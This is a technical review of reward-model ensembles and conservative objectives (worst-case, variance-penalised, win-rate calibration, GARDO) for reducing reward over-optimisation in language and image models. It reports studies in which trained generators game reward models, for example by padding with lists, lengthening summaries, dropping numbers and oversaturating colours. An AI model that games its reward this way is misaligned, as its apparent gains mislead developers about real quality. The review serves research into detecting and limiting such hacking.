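$$R_{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R_i(x), \qquad R_{\text{WCO}}(x)=\min_i R_i(x)$$

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(x)=R_{\text{mean}}(x)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\big(R_i(x)-R_{\text{mean}}(x)\big)^2$$

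Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) takes the mean score and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance between the models' scores. The mean alone isn't conservative, because one model that overrates an output still raises the average. With WCO, the reward won't be too high as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the output.

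Take three images and an ensemble of three:

| Image | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.2 | 0.586 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0.900 |

The mean ranks A above B, and the two conservative rules rank B above A, though the variance penalty does so only narrowly. A's variance is 0.096, so B overtakes A under that penalty only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.35. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which Coste and colleagues also used, A would stay ahead.

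Suppose image C deserves a score of only 0.5, but all three reward models overrate it because of the same mistake. Its scores have zero variance, so every rule ranks it first.

The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap between two means ten times as large but the variances a hundred times as large, so a weight that suits one set of reward models can be much too strong for another.

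The minimum also needs the members to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't give them. Suppose the third model's scores for one prompt are all 10 points lower than the others'. Its ranking is as good as before, but it now always supplies the minimum, and the other two models no longer matter. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small term to the loss:

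$$\eta\,\big(r(x^w,y)+r(x^l,y)\big)^2$$

A centring correction pulls the two scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero, so the scores from all the reward models are centred in roughly the same place. Averaging the models' scores doesn't require this correction, because a constant offset in one model raises or lowers the average for every image for a prompt equally.

### Why disagreement might reveal a guess

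Conservative objectives assume that reward models give similar scores to outputs like those people voted on, but different scores to unfamiliar ones. Scores for unfamiliar images depend partly on chance in training, such as each network's random starting weights.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on language models. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the same source, the models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

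The reward models' scores diverged once one of them was used to select outputs. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. By its own scores, this raised the average by 2.21 points over an ordinary summary. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. So about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the selecting model and its pretraining, and more than half of that excess still appeared in the scores of models that shared the pretraining.

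Training the generator with reinforcement learning made pairs of reward models increasingly disagree about how to rank its outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### First tests, with a large model in place of people

Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model trained on human preferences. They also used this model to label the preferred answer in pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, then trained much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in the seed, which set the scoring head's starting weights and the order of the examples.

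They then used the reward models to select answers in some experiments and to train the generator in others. In best-of-n selection, the generator generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt and the reward model selected one, with no further training. The training experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which was then the standard reinforcement-learning method for language models.

In best-of-n selection with ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all chose answers with higher gold scores than the average single reward model did, by about 30% with clean votes and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the votes were noisy.

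Those percentages overstate the benefit, because a reward score has no natural zero. In the noisy runs, the ensembles' answers beat the single models' answers only about 58% of the time. The three rules had nearly the same win rate, at 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. At that size, the benefit in win rate came almost entirely from using five models rather than from combining their scores conservatively.

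Conservative objectives made more difference in PPO training, where the generator can move much further from its starting point. Without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and noisy votes, generators trained with the variance penalty won 63% of comparisons with generators trained on single models, while those trained on the mean score won 56%. Both figures have a standard deviation of three to four percentage points.

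The reward models' disagreement followed the same pattern. In the noisy runs, the variance between them grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the generator trained on their mean, and to about 1.2 times when it trained with the variance penalty. The penalty directly targets this variance, so the smaller increase confirms that the optimisation worked, but the gold scores are better evidence of whether quality improved.

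In this experiment, however, the gold model supplied both the votes and the final judgement, and the only mistakes in the votes were random flips. The experiment therefore doesn't test how the method handles a consistent bias in the votes, which every member of an ensemble would learn. The Pref-GRPO test has the same limit because its reversals were also random.

Coste and colleagues also kept their reward models frozen, leaving open whether ensembles help when developers keep retraining them on fresh votes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes ensembles with conservative objectives as promising, but notes that over-optimisation under repeated retraining had not been systematically studied. Conservative objectives can also be applied without separate reward models. Direct preference optimisation trains a generator on the votes themselves, and an output's implicit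 reward depends on how much more likely the trained generator is to produce it than the original was. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several generators this way and uses the lowest of their implicit rewards.

### Different seeds in pretraining

The members of those first ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues compared such ensembles with ones whose members had different pretraining seeds. The table gives results for 3-billion-parameter reward models, with five members per ensemble. The reward models selected the best of 64 summaries or of 32 assistant replies. Each figure is how often a larger reward model trained on the same votes scored the selected output above an ordinary output from the same generator.

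| Rule | Summaries: pretraining differs | Summaries: only fine-tuning differs | Replies: pretraining differs | Replies: only fine-tuning differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on replies. Every ensemble did better, and varying the pretraining helped more than varying only the fine-tuning. But taking the minimum score did worse than taking the mean in all four of these comparisons. The conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models, on summaries. When pretraining differed, the mean minus one standard deviation reached 73.1% and the minimum 72.7%, against 72.1% for the mean. Conservative rules may help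 more when the individual models are poor.

In reinforcement learning, differences in pretraining among an ensemble's members could decide whether further optimisation helped or hurt. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the summary writer at several strengths of the KL penalty. With 770-million-parameter reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the gold score from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean of an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members differed in pretraining, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04. With 220-million-parameter reward models, the score fell in all three setups, so diversity alone couldn't make up for weak members.

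These figures may overstate the benefit of ensembles, because the judge was trained on the same votes as the ensemble members. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM-2-Large as the judge, a general language model not trained on those votes, ensembles still beat single models, but there were more signs of hacking. The win rate declined as some generators moved further from their starting point.

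### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found real counterparts to image C: exploits that their most diverse ensembles rewarded just as single models did. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the training votes, but about half of the generator's replies after it was trained on the ensemble. In a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. In a third, which rewarded only factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably to avoid getting them wrong.

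The suggested explanation is that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. For instance, people slightly preferred longer summaries. Five reward models can all learn that longer is better and apply it to lengths that no voter saw. Their scores rise together, so the variance doesn't show that the scores are unreliable. Similarly, visual preference models trained on the same votes could all give higher scores to outputs with saturated colour or unrequested people.

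No cleverer formula would solve this, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove. Leaving aside constant offsets for each prompt, write member $j$'s score as the true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. For any amount $h$,

$$q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h)$$

so the same scores fit a better image with lower errors or a worse image with higher ones. Image C's three scores of 0.9 are what the ensemble would produce for an excellent image with no error, and also for a mediocre one with a shared error of 0.4. Telling them apart takes information from outside the ensemble, such as human votes.

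Errors are often only partly shared, in which case more members help, but less than their number suggests. If $J$ members have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

where $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent members that would do equally well. In an audit of language-model judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. When a generator's outputs are all equally good and the errors are normal, the amount by which the top score is too high is proportional to the standard deviation of the error. Four independent members would halve it,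 whereas four members worth 1.5 would reduce it by about 18%.

The true figure could be higher than 1.5 because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge. They show that noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all members of the ensemble share.

The same analysis exposes a weakness in the variance penalty. Split each error into a shared part and a part peculiar to one member:

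$$e_j=c+u_j$$

The variance between members depends only on the $u_j$, which mostly cancel in the mean, while the shared part $c$ doesn't cancel. Members can therefore disagree widely even where their mean is reliable. If the errors were normal and equally large for every image, the disagreement over an image would be independent of the error in its mean score, and penalising it would only add noise. The penalty is useful if the members' errors, including those that remain in the mean, are larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this condition partly holds, but the exploits they found that members share show that it fails where optimisation is strongest.

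Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules on 120 mathematics problems, where they could check the answers exactly. A small generator wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and an ensemble of five judges picked one. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct solution for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9. The conservative rules' one-problem lead over the mean is no reason to prefer them. Averaged over every possible choice of judges, using five instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The generator produced a correct solution for only 41% of the problems, so stronger generators might give different results.

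### Several heads on one encoder

Five reward models take about five times as much memory and computation as one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduces both by using one language model as a shared encoder and attaching several linear scoring heads with different starting weights. The encoder runs once per output, each head computes a score from the encoder's features, and the lowest score becomes the reward. Each head adds only one weight per feature, which is negligible next to the encoder's 1.3 billion parameters.

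They compared three heads with three complete reward models and with ordinary PPO training on a single reward model, using noisy votes and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under ordinary training, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads avoided most of this decline and reached about the same gold score as the complete models. The heads needed only one pass through the training data, while the complete models needed three. An ensemble of complete models trained for a single pass didn't prevent over-optimisation.

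Sharing an encoder may nevertheless remove the disagreement that an ensemble is supposed to provide. If $h$ is the encoder's feature vector for an image, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constant of head $i$, then two heads differ by

$$R_i-R_j=(w_i-w_j)\cdot h+(b_i-b_j)$$

If the encoder gives a bent racket handle and a straight one the same features, the heads' scores differ by the same amount for both images, and no head can score the bent one lower. Separate encoders might miss different details. Training also makes the heads' weights more similar, because they learn from the same votes with the same loss. Their scores can still differ usefully on features that the votes rarely involved, but only if the encoder represents those features.

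Ahmed and colleagues cite a less favourable result from 2022, when Gleave and Irving found that the uncertainty from several heads on a shared language model was only weakly related to error on summarisation tasks. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their own result differs because their tasks were more varied. But their gold model also came from the same family as their reward models, OPT, so it may have missed errors that the whole family shares.

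A compromise is to share the pretrained weights but give each member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the network's layers, so that members can compute different features. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, cites a direct comparison that found such ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. Their members still start from one pretrained model, which was the less effective arrangement in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

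### Setting the amount of caution, and what it costs

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are closely related. Imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores but pays for moving away from equal weights. With $\tau$ as the price, the resulting reward is

$$\tilde R(x)=-\tau\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-R_i(x)/\tau}\Big)$$

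When $\tau$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from shifting weight between scores, and the result is the mean. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. For intermediate $\tau$, if the scores are normally distributed, the result is the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\tau)$.

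For image A, the full formula with $\tau=1$ gives 0.583, close to the 0.586 from the variance penalty. With $\tau=0.1$, the full formula gives 0.310, but the corresponding variance penalty, with $\lambda=5$, gives 0.156, which is lower than any member's score. The penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than the worst case, whereas the full formula can't fall below the lowest member's score.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, which would leave no extra constant to tune. They report no experiments, and the rule fits older results poorly. Coste and colleagues' successful PPO runs had a KL weight of 0.01, for which the rule gives a $\lambda$ of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for variances that don't reflect the true uncertainty.

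Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly. If scores are normally distributed, the estimate from $k$ reward models has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% with five models and 100% with three. Two images with equally uncertain scores can therefore receive very different penalties by chance.

Even a well-estimated penalty lowers the reward for good but unusual outputs. Suppose image A is an excellent woodcut, and the third reward model scored it 0.2 because its training data contained few woodcuts. The two high scores are then right, and the conservative rules wrongly prefer image B. Coste and colleagues warn that using the minimum can reduce performance for this reason. In Eisenstein and colleagues' table, using the minimum did 0.5 to 2.4 points worse than using the mean, which gives an idea of the size of the loss in text.

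Conservative objectives could further reduce variety in image generation, which preference training already tends to reduce. Group-relative training cancels a penalty that applies equally to every image generated from a prompt. But if one image in eight is a woodcut, the penalty falls mainly on that image, and training makes woodcuts rarer.

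## Do reward-model ensembles reduce over-optimisation in image and video generation?

Papers on image generation often call any combination of reward models an ensemble. This includes composites, which add up rewards for different qualities, such as attractiveness and the presence of the requested objects. If every reward model were perfect, the members of a true ensemble would give identical scores, but those of a composite would still differ. For example, a dull photograph of the right objects would score low for attractiveness and high for containing what was requested.

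Penalising disagreement between the scores in a composite would lower the reward for the dull photograph even though both of its scores are correct. Taking the lowest score would push the generator to improve whichever quality is weakest, which may be a sensible aim but is unrelated to uncertainty.

The scorers in a composite are less likely to share a bias. Preference models trained on the same votes may all give higher scores to vivid colour, whereas an object detector's score depends much less on it.

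Many combinations of visual reward models fall between the two. HPS and PickScore both predict human choices, but they were trained on choices made by different people between different images. When they rank images differently, one model may be wrong, or the two groups of people may have had different tastes.

### Adding an object detector, then an artifact detector

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B on a composite of two rewards, HPS for general preference and Grounding DINO for object detection, although they call it an ensemble. Training on both gave steadier and more moderate improvements than training on either alone. The images were still oversaturated and still contained deformed objects. Hong and colleagues attribute the oversaturation to training that remained biased towards gains in HPS.

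The deformed objects are consistent with the two scorers' failure to distinguish clean images from flawed ones. If neither score reliably drops when an image shows a bent racket handle, the sum of the two won't reliably drop either.

Hong and colleagues therefore added ArtifactReward, their artifact detector. The automatic search that refined its question on about 200 labelled images works in four steps:

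1. The search starts from a plain one-sentence question about unrealistic artifacts.
2. The model answers the question for every labelled image, and the search collects the images it gets wrong.
3. A language model looks at a sample of these errors, describes what the question failed to cover, and rewrites it.
4. Each rewritten question gets a score, the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct labels. The best few go into the next round.

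The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the trained generators on the WISE benchmark. T2I-R1 is an earlier training recipe that sums four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

| Training reward for Janus-Pro-1B | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
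| Grounding DINO | 0.2905 | 0.4100 | 0.4395 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 |
| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.3370 | 0.4945 | 0.5675 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.3335 | 0.5765 | 0.5210 |

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO produced higher realism than either reward alone, and the benefit was clearer on the larger Janus-Pro-7B. On that model, training on either reward alone lowered realism (from 0.547 to 0.517 with Grounding DINO), but training on both raised it to 0.570.

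Realism depended more on what the added rewards measured than on how many there were. Going from two rewards to T2I-R1's four raised realism by 0.014, while adding ArtifactReward to the same two raised it by 0.096. With ArtifactReward included, adding Grounding DINO barely changed realism (0.5760 without it and 0.5765 with it) but improved consistency with the prompt.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating from 0.596 to 0.521. Hong and colleagues consider this an expected trade-off, because the images no longer had exaggerated colours. The drop is harmless or even welcome if GPT-4o had been overrating vivid pictures, but people would have to compare the images to settle that. A second benchmark, which uses fine-tuned models as judges, combines clarity, authenticity and aesthetics into one perception score. Adding ArtifactReward barely changed that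 score (0.4482 before and 0.4494 after), so the large gain in realism may depend on the judge.

### Averaging the ranks of nine scorers

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which extends an ICLR 2026 paper, combines nine reward models to train generators for inpainting, or filling in a masked part of an image. Several of the nine, including HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3, predict human preferences. The combination is only partly an ensemble of such models, and partly a composite, because it also includes CLIPScore and VQAScore, which measure how well the image matches the prompt.

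For each masked image and prompt, a generator made 16 candidates. In the single-scorer version, one scorer ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The ensemble version ranked the candidates separately under each of the nine scorers, averaged each candidate's ranks, and paired the candidates with the best and worst averages. Averaging ranks avoids the problem of scorers using different scales, but it isn't a conservative rule because it doesn't penalise candidates for disagreement among the scorers.

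Yuan and colleagues trained two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and used GPT-4 as the outside judge. GPT-4 rated looks, structure and match to the prompt for a total out of 100. In a check on 500 pairs, it agreed with volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore.

| Scorer that chose the training pairs | BrushNet on BrushBench | BrushNet on EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill on EditBench |
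|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Average rank of all nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

PickScore worked better for BrushNet and HPSv2 worked better for FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the scorers' biases. HPSv2 favours bright light, busy compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore favours dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Training on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid images garish but improved FLUX.1 Fill's plain ones. The ensemble never came first in the table, but its gap to the better scorer was always smaller than the gap between HPSv2 and PickScore for BrushNet. Developers could also use the ensemble without knowing in advance which bias would suit their generator.

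GPT-4's ratings of the trained generators fit this account. BrushNet's colour rating was 81.3 after training on HPSv2, 70.6 after PickScore and 78.5 after the ensemble. FLUX.1 Fill's colour ratings were much closer together, at 71.0, 69.8 and 70.5 in the same order.

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training votes to find where the biases came from. In HPSv2's data, the winning images scored higher than the losing ones by 4.1 points on colour and 3.6 on composition. In PickScore's data, the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. These results explain HPSv2's bias well but PickScore's less well, because nearly neutral votes should produce a neutral scorer rather than one that prefers dim pictures. PickScore may look biased towards plainness only in comparison with HPSv2.

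Yuan and colleagues also increased the number of candidates per prompt and the amount of training data. When HPSv2 chose the pairs, the generators' ratings from HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor kept rising, but their ratings from GPT-4 fell in the later stages. This is the usual pattern of over-optimisation, and the three scorers that had not chosen the pairs did not detect it either. The ensemble gave the best results as training grew. After Yuan and colleagues tuned the training settings, the versions of BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill trained with the ensemble scored 83.1 and 87.6 on BrushBench, and 30 volunteers comparing images blind preferred them to the original generators.

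### Was the simple ensemble still hacked?

Averaging can cancel opposite biases, like those of HPSv2 and PickScore, but it keeps any bias that most of the scorers share. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their ensemble kept such shared biases, based on a comparison with CaPO, an earlier method for combining several rewards. For FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble beat CaPO on eight of the nine scorers, but GPT-4 rated it lower (87.6 against 88.5). For BrushNet, it beat CaPO on only five of the nine, and GPT-4 again rated it lower (83.1 against 83.7).

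The proposed remedy, a calibrated ensemble called CaEN, calculates each candidate's win rate under every scorer, as Pref-GRPO does with one judge, and averages these rates into a single value $R(x)$. Because it counts whole wins, every scorer has the same influence. CaPO instead gives candidate $x_i$ a fractional win of $\sigma\big(R_l(x_i)-R_l(x_j)\big)$ against candidate $x_j$, where $R_l$ is the score from scorer $l$. A scorer whose values differ by only 0.01 therefore always gives a result close to one half and hardly affects the outcome, while a scorer whose values differ by several points dominates.

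A win rate contains the same information as a rank. With 16 candidates and no ties, an image ranked $k$-th beats $16-k$ of the other 15. The calibrated ensemble therefore orders the candidates exactly as the average rank does, if the scorers have equal weights, and what changes is the training loss. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for how far the generator has moved towards the preferred image and away from the rejected one. The ordinary DPO loss always falls as $\Delta_\theta$ grows. CaEN minimises

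$$\big(R(x^w)-R(x^l)-\Delta_\theta\big)^2$$

so the push stops once the gap matches the difference in win rates. If the scorers agree and the two images have win rates of 0.95 and 0.05, the target is 0.9. If they disagree and the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, the target is only 0.3. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs alike. The calibrated version is therefore mildly conservative, since disagreement reduces how far each pair can move the generator.

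The table compares several versions by GPT-4's rating on BrushBench.

| Version | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, DPO loss | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| The same without VQAScore | 83.7 | 89.0 |
| The same with scorers weighted by GPT-4's ratings | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| CaPO | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| CaEN | 83.7 | 88.5 |

The calibrated ensemble gained 0.7 and 0.9 points over the simple one, but these gains may be mostly noise. In the weighted version, each scorer's weight is GPT-4's rating of the generator trained on that scorer's pairs. For FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench, those ratings range only from 83.9 to 84.7, so the weights differ by about 1% and the combined ranking should hardly change. GPT-4's rating still rose by 1.6 points, so the calibrated ensemble's smaller gains don't show that calibration reduced hacking.

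Yuan and colleagues also found that CaEN amplified the biases the scorers share. They offset this by giving more weight to CLIPScore and another scorer trained on image-text pairs rather than preferences, which made the ensemble more of a composite.

All of this training used fixed pairs. The generator was never trained on scores for the images it produced later in training, so training couldn't keep exploiting new errors in the reward models, as it can in Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO. An ensemble that reduces over-optimisation with fixed pairs might still fail under longer online training.

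### Penalising only the suspicious images

*GARDO* takes a different approach and uses disagreement to decide where to apply the KL penalty. The method's developers argue that only images with misleading scores need restraining. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The generator makes 24 images for a prompt, and the training reward scores them.
2. Two other scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, score the same images. All the scores become win rates, meaning the share of images in the batch that an image beats.
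3. An image's uncertainty is its win rate under the training reward minus its average win rate under the two other scorers.
4. The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, at first the top 10%. This share rises or falls slightly if the average uncertainty leaves its recent range.
5. The reference model for the penalty becomes a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 steps at the latest.
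6. Images with positive advantages earn more if they differ from the rest of the group.

An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two scorers has an uncertainty of 0.65. An image that ranks low on the training reward but high on the other scorers has a negative uncertainty, so it isn't penalised. This is sensible because an underrated image isn't a sign of hacking.

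GARDO penalises the change that would make an uncertain image more common but leaves the image's reward and advantage intact, whereas conservative objectives lower the reward itself.

In the main experiments, the training reward was either GenEval or the accuracy of rendered text, while the two other scorers measured looks and general preference. Even perfect versions of these scorers would sometimes disagree because they measure different things, so they form a composite, and some of their disagreement isn't error. A drab photograph of a shop with perfectly spelled lettering would count as uncertain even though its text score is right. The gate may still protect image quality, but it does so by adding criteria that the training reward leaves out rather than by detecting errors in that reward.

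The diversity term works on features from DINOv3, a general image-recognition network. For image $i$ with features $e_i$, the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group is

$$d_i=\min_{j\ne i}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}\right)$$

and a positive advantage becomes $A_i d_i$. Negative advantages stay as they are, so the generator can't profit from a bad image just because it is unusual. The paper describes this as amplifying the reward for diverse images. But images of one prompt are usually similar, with average distances of about 0.2 in these experiments, so multiplying by $d_i$ should shrink nearly every positive advantage and shrink those of near-duplicates most.

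### What GARDO gained, and which part gained it

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 were not used in training. The paper also counts the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as unseen measures, but the table omits them because they set the gate. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, multiplied by 100.

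| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalised run and avoided most of the damage seen in that run, although its two held-out scores were still slightly below the original generator's. The run with the ordinary penalty kept both scores above the original's but learned more slowly. It also left out the division by the group's standard deviation. Training it until it also reached 0.95 would have made the comparison fairer.

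Experiments with DiffusionNFT come closer to such a comparison. Training with GARDO for 400 steps gave higher scores than training with an ordinary penalty for 1,200 steps. GenEval was 0.95 against 0.90, PickScore 22.59 against 21.96, and HPSv3 12.17 against 10.04. However, diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6 with GARDO, only slightly better than the 13.7 with the ordinary penalty.

An ordinary penalty can also make it harder for a generator to learn something the original could rarely do. The researchers trained generators to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original managed 1% of the time. GRPO succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a penalty of 0.04 on every image, while GARDO succeeded 38% of the time.

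These results don't show that the disagreement signal itself helps, because the experiments removed only the diversity term and never tested the gate and the moving reference separately. GARDO applied a penalty with a weight of 0.04 to about a tenth of the images, an average of 0.004 per image, while the comparison run in the table applied 0.01 to every image. Part of GARDO's speed may therefore come from a weaker penalty overall. Applying the same penalty to a random tenth of the images, with the same moving reference, would show whether choosing them by disagreement matters.

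The moving reference also weakens the restraint as training goes on. With a fixed reference and a penalty of weight $\beta$ on every image, the best possible generator produces images in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde R/\beta}$, where $\tilde R$ is the training reward. If that generator becomes the new reference and training again reaches its optimum, the exponent doubles. After $n$ rounds the result is

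$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{n\tilde R/\beta}$$

which is what a single penalty of weight $\beta/n$ would have produced. A run of 2,000 steps has about 20 resets or more. No real run reaches its optimum between resets, so this overstates the effect, but the penalty clearly limits the speed of drift more than its total extent. In the text-rendering experiment, extending GARDO from 600 to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 slipped from 9.75 to 9.51 and PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31. Those losses are small, but they are in the direction one would expect.

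The paper also tested a plain composite reward, weighted 80% to text accuracy and 10% to each of the two other scorers. Text accuracy rose more slowly than with GARDO, which is unsurprising because a fifth of the reward went to other things. The comparison doesn't show which run produced better pictures.

Only one experiment, which trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, used a human-preference model as the training reward. ImageReward also models human preferences, so here it was close to a true fellow member of an ensemble. GARDO raised the HPSv2 score faster than Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty and did better on held-out scorers. In the sample images, Flow-GRPO added unnecessary details that GARDO mostly didn't. This experiment is the most relevant to preference models, but people should also rate its images, since all the measurements come from other learned scorers.

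### A variance penalty on two preference models

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) came closest to directly testing a conservative objective on preference models. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, they combined ImageReward and PickScore and subtracted a multiple of the variance between them, the same formula that Coste and colleagues used for text.

They first put the two scores on a common scale with a method called TextNorm. For a prompt such as "two dogs", a language model writes similar prompts with different meanings, such as "three dogs" or "two cats". With $y_0$ for the real prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for the alternatives, the normalised score of image $x$ is

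$$\tilde r(x,y_0)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m}e^{\,r(x,y_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the score responds to differences. The result is close to 1 if the image fits the real prompt much better than any alternative, and low if several prompts fit about equally well. Kim and colleagues treat it as a measure of the reward model's confidence.

To test the scores, they had three annotators judge whether each of 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched its prompt. They then measured how often a matching image outscored a non-matching one for the same prompt. This happened 76.4% of the time with PickScore alone, 78.0% with PickScore and TextNorm, and 82.2% with both models and TextNorm, so most of the improvement came from adding the second model. The combination was a plain average for 300 of the 550 prompts and used the variance penalty for the other 250, so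 these figures don't show whether the penalty did better than averaging.

The variance penalty was probably mild. Normalised scores lie between 0 and 1, so if one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.5, their mean is 0.7 and their variance is 0.04. With a weight of 1, subtracting the variance lowers the reward only from 0.7 to 0.66.

Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the combined score in two ways, and three annotators compared its images with those from the original generator and from generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore alone. When the generator learned from a fixed set of its own best images, its images won about twice as many comparisons on prompt match as they lost, with similar image quality. When it learned through reinforcement learning (DDPO), its advantage on prompt match was larger, but image quality got worse. Each method used only 10 prompts from each of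 the benchmark's three sets.

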